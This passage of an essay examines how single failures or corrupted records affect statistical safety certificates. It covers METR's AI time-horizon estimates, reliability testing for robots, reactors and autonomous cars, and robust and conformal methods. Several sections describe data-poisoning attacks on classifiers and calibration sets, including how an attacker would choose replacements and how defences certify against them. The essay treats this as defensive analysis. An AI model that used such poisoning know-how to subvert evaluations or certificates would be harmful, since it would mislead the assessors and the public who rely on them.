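With 1,000 points, the confidence interval already allows for a shift in the mean more than twice as large as removing the top 1% can produce. With a million points, that removal shifts the mean by nearly 14 times the margin of error. Large samples look less sensitive in the last column, where the number of points needed to shift the mean by one margin of error rises from 10 to about 550, even though their share of the data falls from 10% to less than 0.06%.

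The sample size at which removing 1% of the data outweighs the usual margin of error is different for other kinds of data. For the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers, Broderick and colleagues calculated a figure of only 0.0022, compared with 0.027 above. Outliers make the shift larger, but they increase the standard deviation even more. A test record in which exactly 1% of trials are failures reaches the ceiling of about 0.1, because removing those trials takes the observed failure rate to zero. For such a record, the crossover comes at about 380 trials.

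The two measures are closely related, which partly supports the sceptics. The t-statistic is the distance between an estimate and its threshold divided by the standard error, and a value above about 1.96 counts as significant. Dividing the t-statistic by √n gives the signal-to-noise ratio that governs the dropping-data check. So if the influence scores follow a familiar distribution, a reader can roughly predict the outcome of the check from the t-statistic and the sample size, much as with the fragility index. In a sample of 22,000, about the size of the Oregon Medicaid study, removing the right 1% would reverse the sign of any estimate with a t-statistic below about 3.9. Some of those estimates would have p-values as low as 0.0001, so a reader who saw only the p-value would not know that the result was fragile in this sense.

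A confidence interval describes how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the same random sampling many times, while the dropping-data check shows how the estimate would change if the sample had systematically missed particular points. When points go missing at random, the interval is the better guide. The standard deviation of the resulting shift in the mean is the standard error multiplied by √(α / (1 − α)), where α is the share lost. Losing a random 1% typically moves the mean by a tenth of a standard error. Losing a random half moves it by about one standard error, so the two approaches roughly coincide. They also agree when the analyst happens to remove the share at which the worst shift equals the margin of error, such as 2.6% of 1,000 normally distributed points.

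Real departures from random sampling usually fall between random omission and the worst case. Households that refuse a survey differ from those that answer, but they are unlikely to be exactly the ones whose absence would weaken the conclusion most. A check that drops the most influential points can therefore be too pessimistic, while an interval that assumes random sampling does not account for systematic differences at all.

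When Broderick and colleagues removed one household from the Mexican trial, the new estimate was still well inside the original interval. Removing 15 moved it almost exactly to the upper end, so the interval roughly covered both changes. But it was wide enough to cover the single household's influence largely because that household was in the sample. Removing it cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. If the surveyors had missed that household, the reported interval would have been about −6 to +7 dollars, and readers would have ruled out large losses with much more confidence.

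### A few tasks in METR's benchmark

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has faced the same question with its best-known measurement, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures capability, so a long horizon is not a failure, but it bears on safety when a developer argues that a model cannot yet carry out some dangerous project on its own.

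METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR gives each model several attempts at every task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls with the task's length t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its estimates depended on choices like the shape of this curve and the selection of tasks. Much of the analysis concerned Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

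One test left out the 34 tasks that METR had made public, in case models had seen them in training. This changed the estimate by 5 to 10% for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the fall almost entirely to RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks that are all public. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had failed every attempt at one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 50% or less to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR thought the scores were probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 was also good at similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. It also thought the result showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

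METR had not searched for the 34 tasks whose removal would lower the estimate most. Removing those tasks would have lowered it by at least as much.

Part of the reason is that Opus 4.6's success rate fell gradually with task length. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. On a curve this shallow, lowering the success rate near the 12-hour mark by five percentage points shortens the 50% horizon by nearly 30%. There were also few long tasks to constrain the curve, even though METR (2026) had just increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

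An influential point can push an estimate in the opposite direction from the one a reader would expect. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it much shallower, and the shallower curve drops to 50% at a longer task length.

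### What METR's intervals cover

METR took a position close to the sceptics' when it responded to concerns about task selection by saying that its wide confidence intervals already reflect the choice of tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate from private tasks alone falls well within that interval.

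METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new data sets from the existing one and refitting the curve each time. It draws families of related tasks first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, always allowing repeats. Some of the resampled suites happen to leave out most of the RE-Bench tasks, and those suites contribute to the lower end of the interval. This supports the sceptics, because the interval does reflect the influence of a few tasks. It would also have protected a cautious user who needed assurance that Opus 4.6 could not handle 20-hour tasks. That user should have looked at the upper end of the interval, which was 66 hours and gave no such assurance, whichever point estimate they preferred.

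Bootstrapping only resamples tasks that METR already has, and none of them took longer than 30 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the horizon as the length at which a model succeeds half the time on tasks drawn from a particular distribution. A different distribution has a different horizon, and the interval doesn't apply to it. In notes published in January 2026, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. By comparison, the upper end of its interval for Opus 4.5 on the usual tasks (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) was only about 11 times the lower end.

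The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the length of each task. Experts guessed the length of many tasks, and METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings were within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR tentatively corrected for this noise, which reduced the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25 to 40%, but warned against taking those figures too literally.

Bad labels become a much bigger problem at the success rates that safety claims usually need. According to the January notes, measuring a 99% horizon requires around 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, close to the robot's 299 trials. For the measurement to work, far fewer than 1% of those tasks can be faulty. If a broken scoring program made 2% of them impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Resampling the same faulty tasks would produce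 a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer.

### Why the trend is steadier than the estimates

METR has always put more weight on how fast time horizons are growing than on any one model's horizon, and the growth rate is much less sensitive. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised individual horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

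Most of the difference arises because METR measures growth as the slope of log horizon against release date. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor c, each logarithm shifts by log c and the slope stays the same. The horizons also span several orders of magnitude, so even a 40% error that isn't uniform across them has little effect on a line fitted through them all.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out this way. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the doubling time. The RE-Bench result does not cancel out either, because it affected the newest model far more than its predecessors. This matters for judging whether progress has recently sped up. A steady trend is also little help to a developer who has to show that a particular model is below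 a limit.

Since May 2026, METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite's tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones.

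Some of the new work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. METR could not have learned this by resampling its original tasks, because a program scored them all automatically.

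## The view that one failure should be able to overturn a safety claim

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars want a safety claim to be sensitive to failures. Suppose an assessor doesn't know whether the warehouse robot fails once in 100 trials or once in 1,000. A pass hardly helps the assessor decide, because the robot would pass 99% of trials at the higher failure rate and 99.9% at the lower one. A failure is ten times as likely at the higher rate, and it would take about 254 further passes to cancel it out. A single failure counts more against a firm that claims failures are rarer. If the choice were between one failure in 100,000 and one in a million, it would take about 256,000 passes to cancel out a failure.

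A method that resists outliers would discard the information from a single failure. Using the median protected the sleep data from a misplaced decimal point, but the median outcome of 300 robot trials would remain a pass until half of them had failed.

Clean records also support weaker predictions than people might expect. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) calculate the chance that a system will get through its next stretch of use without failing, assuming the assessor initially treated every failure rate as equally likely. After 299 clean trials, the chance that the next 299 will also be clean is only about 50%. If the system had failed once in the first 299, that chance would be about 25%.

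### Extending a test after a failure

A firm that expects an occasional failure can commit in advance to 473 trials with at most one failure, instead of 299 with none. Passing either test supports the 1% claim at 95% confidence, but a good robot is more likely to pass the longer one. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 92% chance of passing it, compared with 74% for the shorter test.

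Now suppose the firm plans 299 trials, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 473. The final record looks the same as under the longer plan, but the robot has had two chances to pass. If its true failure rate is 1%, it has a 5.0% chance of passing at trial 299 and a further 2.6% chance of failing once in those trials and then passing at trial 473. The total of 7.6% exceeds the permitted 5%, so the firm can no longer claim 95% confidence. If the firm would also have extended the test to 628 trials after a second failure, the robot's total chance of passing rises to 9.3%.

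The firm could allow for an extension in advance, but the first 299 trials use up nearly all of the permitted 5% error. To stay within that limit after one failure, the firm would have to continue to a total of 874 trials without a second failure.

Starting again from zero has the same problem. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system will eventually pass if the tester keeps repeating the test, even without repairs. A robot with a 1% failure rate is more likely than not to pass a 299-trial test by the fourteenth attempt.

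One example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility offered to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. This takes 4,603 simulated emergencies with no failures, or 6,636 with one. The regulator would insist on a repair after any failure, so the two sides had to decide how long the next test should be. Repeating the original test would ignore the evidence from the failure, which matters most when the failure comes early. This option seemed cautious because it also gave no credit for earlier successes.

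Littlewood and Wright's alternative counts all the demands together. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software must pass 5,635 more. If it comes at the end of the first test, 2,033 more are enough. They preferred a stricter version, which requires 99% confidence that the software will survive its next 46 demands and always makes the second test longer than the first.

These rules extend a test after a failure, which seems to be what the robot's firm must not do, but they use a different meaning of "confidence". In the exact binomial limit, confidence describes how often a procedure would pass bad systems, so every opportunity to pass counts. Littlewood and Wright use Bayesian confidence, the probability of the claim given the assessor's earlier beliefs and the evidence, which is the same whether or not anyone planned the extension. The two calculations give totals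 that differ by a single demand, so readers can't tell which kind of confidence a certificate uses if it states only "99% confidence".

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian confidence depends on a prior, which describes how likely the assessor thought each failure rate was before the test. When the test produces few or no failures, the shape of the prior can largely determine the result, and nobody can justify that shape in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference computes the lowest confidence in a safety claim across all priors consistent with what the assessor can justify, instead of relying on a single prior.

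In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to records that contain failures.

The assessor first writes down the beliefs her evidence supports. Suppose simulations and checks on a simple backup brake make her 90% confident that the robot fails in at most 1 in 10,000 trials. She is also certain that it fails in at least 1 in a million, because brakes occasionally break. She doesn't specify how her belief is spread within those ranges.

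Infinitely many priors fit these statements. Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst of them needs only two possible failure rates, a good one, g, with probability θ (here 90%) and a bad one, b, with the remaining 10%. If the robot fails k times in n trials, the lowest confidence that its failure rate is within the limit is

C = θ L(g) / [θ L(g) + (1 − θ) L(b)], where L(x) = x^k (1 − x)^(n−k)

L(x) measures how well a failure rate of x fits the record. In the worst prior, g is the rate that fits the record worst among those the assessor's beliefs allow, and b is the rate above the limit that fits it best. For a record with no failures, g is one in 10,000 and b is just above 1%. The lowest confidence then reaches 95% after 76 trials, far fewer than 299, because the assessor started with a strong belief that the robot was safe.

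Suppose the robot fails on trial 77. The worst prior now puts g at the assumed minimum of one in a million, where a failure is least likely, and the lowest confidence falls from 95% to about 0.2%. To get back to 95%, the robot needs 992 trials in total with no second failure. Every tenfold reduction in the assumed minimum failure rate adds about 230 trials. If the assessor won't assume a minimum, no number of passes will restore her confidence, because under the worst prior a good robot could never have failed.

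### How many miles offset one fatality

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer, and assumes that its rate is no lower than one fatal event per 10^15 miles. This assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. An earlier RAND Corporation study, which used no prior beliefs, required 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, so the conservative method can require more or fewer miles than RAND's, depending on the assessor's initial confidence.

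Zhao and colleagues then imagine that the car kills someone, the company blames bad luck, and the regulator lets it continue driving to prove its point. They ask how many more clean miles would restore the claim that the car's record supported just before the fatality. Their formula gives these figures:

| Clean miles before the fatality | Fatal events per billion miles, 95% limit | Further clean miles needed |
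|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 10.9 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 0.86 | 16 billion |
| 20 billion | 0.15 | 66 billion |
| 100 billion | 0.116 | 8.9 billion |
| Approaching infinity | 0.109 | 9.2 billion |

In the first row, offsetting one fatality after 69 million miles takes more than twenty times that distance. The required distance rises at first because a longer clean record supports a stricter claim, which is harder to restore. It falls once the claim is almost as strict as the company's original target, because one fatality does little to distinguish between two nearly equal rates.

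A company can avoid most of this extra driving by making a weaker claim. A car with one fatality needs about 1.56 billion miles in total to show that it is as safe as a human driver. A fleet that has driven 20 billion miles without a fatality could therefore have one and still make that claim without further driving.

### A driving monitor that can fail in two ways

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitoring program that checks each manoeuvre a self-driving car intends to make and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor fails if it intervenes unnecessarily (a false alarm) or allows something dangerous (a miss), and the safety claim is a limit on the combined rate of both failures. The assessor starts out 90% confident that this rate is no higher than 1.09 in 10 billion, and wants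 95% confidence in a somewhat higher limit.

Whether the analysis separates the two types of failure makes no difference until one failure occurs, and then it makes a very large difference.

Suppose first that the assessor assumes a minimum only for the combined rate. If the monitor then misses a danger, her lowest confidence falls to zero and stays there no matter how many correct decisions follow. This happens because her stated beliefs allow for the possibility that every good monitor sometimes gives false alarms but never misses a danger, in which case the miss would prove that this monitor was bad.

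The assessor can rule this out by assuming that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10^−15. The lowest confidence can then recover, but slowly. After about 9 × 10^11 failure-free classifications and one failure, the monitor needs about 10^13 more. Under models that record only that a failure occurred, not its type, it needs about a thousand times fewer. If 10,000 cars ran day and night, each with a monitor making ten classifications a second, the period before the failure would last three to four months and the recovery about three years.

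Salako and Muhammad show that the simpler model can be too optimistic when an assessor doesn't know which type of failure occurred, even though it might seem the cautious choice. They recommend calculating the lowest confidence for each possible combination of failure types and using the smallest result.

The zero means that the assessor's stated beliefs cannot guarantee any confidence in the claim. It does not show that the monitor is unsafe. The worst prior also depends on which error occurred. After a miss, it is a prior under which good monitors never miss, and after a false alarm, it is one under which they never give false alarms. Salako and Muhammad accept that nobody could choose this degree of scepticism in advance, but they argue that the assessor's evidence did not rule it out.

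Much of the effect of one failure therefore comes from an assumption about extremely small probabilities. Raising the minimum for each type from zero to 10^−15 makes recovery very long instead of impossible, yet no feasible test could tell the two values apart. An assessor can support a nonzero minimum with evidence that comparable detectors all make some errors, but she needs to set it before the test. If she adds it after a failure has reduced her confidence to zero, she is adjusting the standard to suit the result, as the robot's firm did when it extended its test.

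These calculations also treat each classification as independent, although successive ones often concern the same few seconds of road. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allowed for correlation between tests. In their vehicle example, two failures in a row required more testing afterwards than two separate ones. A very long run without failures could reduce confidence, because it might mean that the tests were too easy or that the check for failures was faulty.

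### When a recorded failure can be set aside

A firm may object that the failure was a recording error, that it had nothing to do with the claim, or that engineers have since fixed the cause. Any of these may be true, but the firm has a strong reason to look for such explanations after a failure and none after a pass.

Removing a failure needs stricter rules than removing a pass, because wrongly removing a failure can certify a bad robot, while wrongly removing a pass may mean a good robot has to run another trial. If reviewers wrongly excused half of all genuine failures, a robot that fails 1% of the time would pass the 299-trial test 22% of the time instead of 5%. If they wrongly excused one in five, it would still pass 9% of the time.

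In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) require accurate labels for any statistical claim about software. The assessor must show, and document, that the test detected every failure and recorded no false ones. If a second sensor recorded that a robot stopped in time, that would be good evidence that the run was wrongly labelled a failure, but the developer's opinion that the robot probably stopped would not be.

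Salako and Muhammad describe a labelling procedure that leaves less room for argument. A rule written in advance defines the correct decision without using the monitor's score. The rule is hard to apply when the monitor intervenes, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show whether the braking was necessary. Reviewers have to work out what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends partly on the simulation's assumptions. Salako and Muhammad's confidence calculations do not allow for doubtful labels. If the evidence leaves real doubt about whether a failure was labelled correctly, the cautious course is to keep counting it.

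The same review should cover passed trials, because if the firm rewatches only the failures, it can find only the errors that hurt its case.

Whether a failure is relevant depends on what the certificate claims, and a harmless failure can still be relevant. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature sensor briefly gives a false high reading. The safety system should open a valve but fails to do so. Nothing dangerous happens because the reactor was never hot, but the failure still counts against the safety system's reliability, since the system might fail the same way when the reactor is hot.

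ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for driver-assistance systems, is similarly strict in its example of automatic emergency braking. The example requires unintended braking to happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, although not every unintended braking would cause a collision (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

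A failure is irrelevant if it happened in conditions that the claim doesn't cover. But the firm must then exclude every trial in those conditions, because the passes there don't support the claim either. Suppose the robot's one failure in 300 trials happened on a wet floor, and 40 of the trials took place on wet floors. If the firm restricts its claim to dry floors, it has only 260 trials, all passes. These support a limit of 1.15% on the failure rate, so the firm still can't claim 1%. It must also keep the robot off wet floors.

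A firm that repairs a robot after a failure cannot discard the failure as evidence about the old design and keep the 299 earlier passes as evidence about the new one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accept that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the failure obsolete, but those passes also came from the old design.

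Littlewood and Wright give no credit for a repair because test results don't show how much of the failure rate came from the repaired fault. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average, so fixing one would barely lower the failure rate. A fault that appears within a few hundred realistic trials probably causes failures much more often, so fixing it probably does help, but the size of the benefit is unknown. A repair can also fail or introduce a new fault, even after a long history of successful repairs.

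Replaying the failed trial can show that the robot now handles that situation, but it provides little evidence about other situations, especially if the repair involved retraining. In nuclear practice, according to Salako and Zhao, engineers fix the system and restart testing with a new sequence of demands. A fresh test of 299 trials may be shorter or longer than continuing the original test to a total of 473. Continuing would take 463 more trials after a failure on trial 10, but only 223 after a failure on trial 250. A cautious assessor could require whichever is longer.

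Some old evidence may still count in part after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied an unchanged car moving from winter to summer driving, with an assessor who was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones. They left the study of software changes for future work.

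Zhao and colleagues' 2020 study considered a new version of a car whose predecessor had driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor was certain that the new version was no worse, it needed no further testing to support the claim of human-level safety. If the assessor was 99% confident, it needed another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needed 170 million. Both methods assume that the earlier record was clean, so neither gives a way to decide how much credit a system should get for passes that came before a failure and a repair.

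## The view that no single point should be able to decide a certificate

Letting one failure overturn a safety claim makes sense if the failure and the passes were recorded correctly. Statisticians who work on robust methods assume that some records are wrong, and computer security researchers add that someone may have falsified them. A developer has an obvious motive to record a failed trial as a pass. Outsiders may also be able to tamper with the data, because firms buy labels from contractors and collect training examples from the public internet. In 2020, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues showed in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* that barely visible changes to training images could shrink a classifier's average certified radius (how far an image can change with its predicted label guaranteed to stay the same) by more than 30% for a chosen class.

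Checking every record helps, but some errors will get through. On this view, the certification procedure should therefore limit how much any one data point can affect the certificate.

### How far a few bad records can move an estimate

An estimate can be wrong enough to cause serious harm before it breaks down completely. Ke and Avella Medina's threshold breakdown point therefore measures the share of the data someone would have to replace to move the estimate by a chosen amount, η.

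Its counterpart, the m-sensitivity, is the largest change that replacing a fixed number of points, m, can cause. Similar quantities had already appeared in differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing any one person's data, where analysts also have to limit the effect of a single record.

Finding the worst replacements could mean searching through infinitely many data sets. For one large family of estimates, Ke and Avella Medina give an exact formula instead. Each estimate θ̂ in this family solves

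Σ ψ(xᵢ − θ̂) = 0

where ψ is a non-decreasing function that sets how strongly each data point pulls. If ψ(u) = u, the solution is the mean. Huber's estimate limits the pull to some constant c, so a point further than c from the estimate pulls no harder than a point exactly c away.

To raise Huber's estimate as far as possible, an attacker would take the m smallest values and make them enormous. Each would then pull upwards with strength c. With the data in increasing order, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, the upward m-sensitivity is the largest η for which

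ψ(x₍ₘ₊₁₎ − θ̂ − η) + … + ψ(x₍ₙ₎ − θ̂ − η) + mc ≥ 0

The downward version is the mirror image, and the overall m-sensitivity is the larger of the two.

For Hampel's ten sleep differences, with c set to one hour, Huber's estimate is 1.40 hours. Replacing the smallest value, 0.0, with an enormous positive one raises the estimate to 1.65, and replacing the largest, 4.6, with an enormous negative one lowers it to 1.11. The 1-sensitivity is the larger of these two changes, 0.29 hours.

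| Values replaced | Largest shift in the mean | Largest shift in Huber's estimate | Largest shift in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 0.29 hours | 0.05 hours |
| 2 | unlimited | 0.55 hours | 0.30 hours |
| 3 | unlimited | 0.84 hours | 0.80 hours |
| 4 | unlimited | 2.20 hours | 2.20 hours |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

Huber's estimate and the median have the same breakdown point, 5/10, but a single bad value can move Huber's estimate almost six times as far as it can move the median. Four bad values can move either estimate by more than two hours, although neither has yet broken down.

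Often an attacker needs to move the estimate in only one direction. To overturn a claim that the average difference exceeds one hour, the attacker has to lower the estimate. That takes replacing one data point if the estimate is the mean, two if it is Huber's estimate, and three if it is the median.

An estimate with a high breakdown point can still resist small amounts of bad data very poorly. *A local breakdown property of robust tests in linear regression* studies the breakdown slope, a measure of local stability from earlier work by He and two colleagues. Roughly, the slope compares the amount of bad data with the movement that data causes in the estimate, when both are small. The paper shows that the slope is zero for every regression estimate that depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, even though some of these estimates have a breakdown point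 of one-half. If the warehouse firm fitted its robot's stopping distances with one of them, a few bad records could tilt the line by a surprising amount.

### How many changes reverse a decision

Zhang (1996), in *The sample breakdown points of tests*, applied the idea to decisions and worked out the decision breakdown point of the t-test and several other tests. Ke and Avella Medina extend it to any test that checks whether a fixed value lies inside an interval around an estimate. They combine the sensitivities of the estimate and its standard error, because an attacker can shift the interval or change its width. For many tests this gives upper and lower bounds instead of an exact number.

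They also treat losing a safety certificate separately from gaining one. A robot with one failure in 300 trials does not qualify for the 1% claim, but it would if someone falsified the record of that failure. With 20 failures in 1,000 trials, someone would have to falsify 16 records for the robot to qualify.

Strong results are harder to overturn. Ke and Avella Medina simulated samples of 500 to 2,000 values and tested whether the true mean was zero. The share of the data needed to overturn a rejection, called the decision breakdown point, grew as the true mean moved further from zero but increased only slightly with sample size. Under suitable conditions, as the sample grows, the breakdown point approaches the share of the whole population that someone would have to replace to reverse the decision.

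The robot's certificate follows the same pattern. If the record has no failures, overturning the 1% claim takes one changed trial out of 299 (0.33%), five out of 1,000 (0.5%) or 84 out of 10,000 (0.84%). With more testing, the share gets closer to 1% but never exceeds it, because a record with 1% failures can't support the claim.

One of Ke and Avella Medina's examples is a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which ten men took calcium and eleven took a placebo. The original result was not statistically significant. Falsifying one man's measurement could make it significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the 0.1% level.

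A different sample of 21 men would have produced a somewhat different sensitivity. Li and Zhang showed in *Breakdown properties of location M-estimators* that in large samples, breakdown points are roughly normally distributed around a long-run value. To estimate how much the sensitivity varies between samples, Ke and Avella Medina use a bootstrap that gives every data point a random weight averaging 1, recalculates the estimate and its sensitivity, and repeats the process many times. In the calcium trial, even the upper end of the resulting 95% interval for the 1-sensitivity was too small to reverse the test at the 0.1% level.

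This bootstrap is of little use for the robot's 299 passes, because they remain passes however they are weighted. The interval would have zero width, even though another 299 trials might well include a failure. The theory behind the bootstrap also assumes continuous measurements, not pass-or-fail outcomes.

### Allowing for falsified trials

An assessor can give a certificate based on counts the protection this view requires with little mathematics. If she thinks up to k of the recorded passes may be failures, she adds k to the failure count before calculating the limit. With k = 1, the 1% claim requires 473 clean trials instead of 299.

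The extra trials protect against a single altered result. If someone can secretly change one failure to a pass, a robot that fails 1% of the time would get through the 299-trial test about 20% of the time, instead of 5%. The stricter rule, which requires 473 clean trials, keeps that chance below 5%. However, it also rejects more good robots. A robot that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 62% chance of producing 473 clean trials, compared with 74% for 299.

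A recorded failure still counts in full under this rule. If the robot fails once in 473 trials, the assessor treats the record as containing two failures and refuses the certificate. A genuine failure can therefore still decide the outcome, though a falsified pass no longer can, which removes most of the apparent conflict with the engineers who want failures to count heavily.

This kind of protection is strictly limited. If a share ε of the trials may conceal failures, a robot that fails at rate ε can produce a record with no failures, so no procedure can certify a limit below ε. The median tolerates bad values in almost half of a sample, but a certificate for a 1% limit can't tolerate falsification of even 1% of its trials. For a limit of one in a million, the tolerable share is below one in a million.

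Choosing k is also difficult. Someone with access to the test log may be able to change fifty entries as easily as one, and a bug in the scoring program may mislabel every trial of one type. Counting bad test days or bad sensors may be more realistic than counting bad trials.

### A conformal prediction example

Some procedures limit the effect of a single point without any special adjustment. Suppose the robot's camera software lists every label it can't rule out for the object ahead, such as "pallet", "forklift" or "person", and the robot stops whenever the list includes "person". Conformal prediction sets the length of these lists so that they include the correct label with a chosen probability, called the coverage.

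The firm takes 999 labelled images that it did not use for training and scores each one by how badly the correct label fits the software's output. For 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The new image's correct label also has a score, which makes 1,000 scores. If all the images come independently from the same population and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The list includes the correct label exactly when the new score is among the lowest 950, which happens with probability 950/1,000.

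An attacker who can replace one calibration score does the most harm by taking a score above the cut-off and making it very small. The scores that were below it each move up one place, so the old 949th smallest becomes the cut-off and guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 94.9%. No single replacement can lower coverage further, because the calculation uses only the order of the scores. Replacing m scores lowers coverage by at most m tenths of a percentage point, and the firm can guard against one bad score by using the 951st smallest as the cut-off.

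The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. With any one set, coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points, so chance in which images are drawn affects coverage more than one bad score does. A safety certificate also needs a stated confidence level. To be 95% confident that its software reaches 95% coverage, the firm should use the 961st smallest score, or the 962nd if it wants to allow for one falsified score.

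### Prediction sets certified against poisoned data

A smaller calibration set gives each point more influence. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a coverage target of 90%. An attacker who changed one well-chosen label in the calibration data reduced coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two reduced it to 85.9%. The 2.5-point drop for one label is surprisingly large, because the calibration sets they describe have 100 to 150 examples, so one rank accounts for at most 1 percentage point.

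Their defence computes a cut-off for every way up to k labels might be wrong and uses the most cautious one. With one changed label, this restored coverage to 90.0%. On clean data, the average list grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58.

An average can stay close to its target while individual predictions change. An attacker might make the robot's software drop "person" from one list while hardly affecting overall coverage. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) certify individual lists. They guarantee that an attacker who adds, deletes or relabels a given number of examples can't remove a label from a list, or can't add one.

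Their method divides the training images into, say, 100 parts and trains a separate classifier on each, so adding or deleting one image affects only one classifier. It assigns each image to a part by the sum of its pixel values, so an attacker cannot disturb every part by reordering the data. A label's score depends on how many classifiers vote for it. The method divides the calibration images in the same way, calculates a separate cut-off and list of labels from each part, and keeps the labels that appear in enough lists.

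In one experiment, Scholten and Günnemann split 1,000 calibration images into 22 parts, again with a 90% target. By their formula, a label must then appear in at least 18 of the 22 lists to be included in the final list. A label that appears in all 22 can be removed from four and still be included, so with four poisoned images the method could guarantee that more than 93% of the final lists would lose no labels. With five, it can't guarantee that any label will stay. Adding a label is much harder for an attacker, because one that appears in none of the lists would have to enter 18. With 15 poisoned images, more than 87% of the final lists were still certain to gain no labels.

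Protection against poisoned training images was weaker and cost more:

| Data the attacker can change | Poisoned images | Lists certain to lose no labels | Average labels per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 4 | over 93% | 0.94 |
| Training only | 4 | over 34% | 3.18 |
| Both | 3 of each | over 31% | 3.41 |

Altering the training data can change the scores of both the new image and the calibration images, which makes the worst case harder to rule out. Each classifier also learns from only a hundredth of the data, which lowers its accuracy. Scholten and Günnemann report that this loss becomes a problem on harder tasks with more classes. The robot would make many unnecessary stops if its lists contained a third of all possible labels.

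High coverage targets also require much more calibration data. Each part must contain at least 1/α − 1 examples, where α is the permitted share of misses. For 22 parts, that is at least 198 examples in total at 90% coverage, 2,178 at 99% and nearly 22,000 at 99.9%.

Poisoned training data can't break the average coverage guarantee if the calibration images are clean and the attacker doesn't know them, because the calibration step measures whatever classifier the training produced. An attacker who knows the images could make the classifier do well on them and badly elsewhere, which is a good reason to keep calibration and test data secret.

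### What limits on influence can hide

The unusual data point may record the harm that the certificate is about. A procedure that limits the point's effect can't distinguish a corrupted record from a rare disaster.

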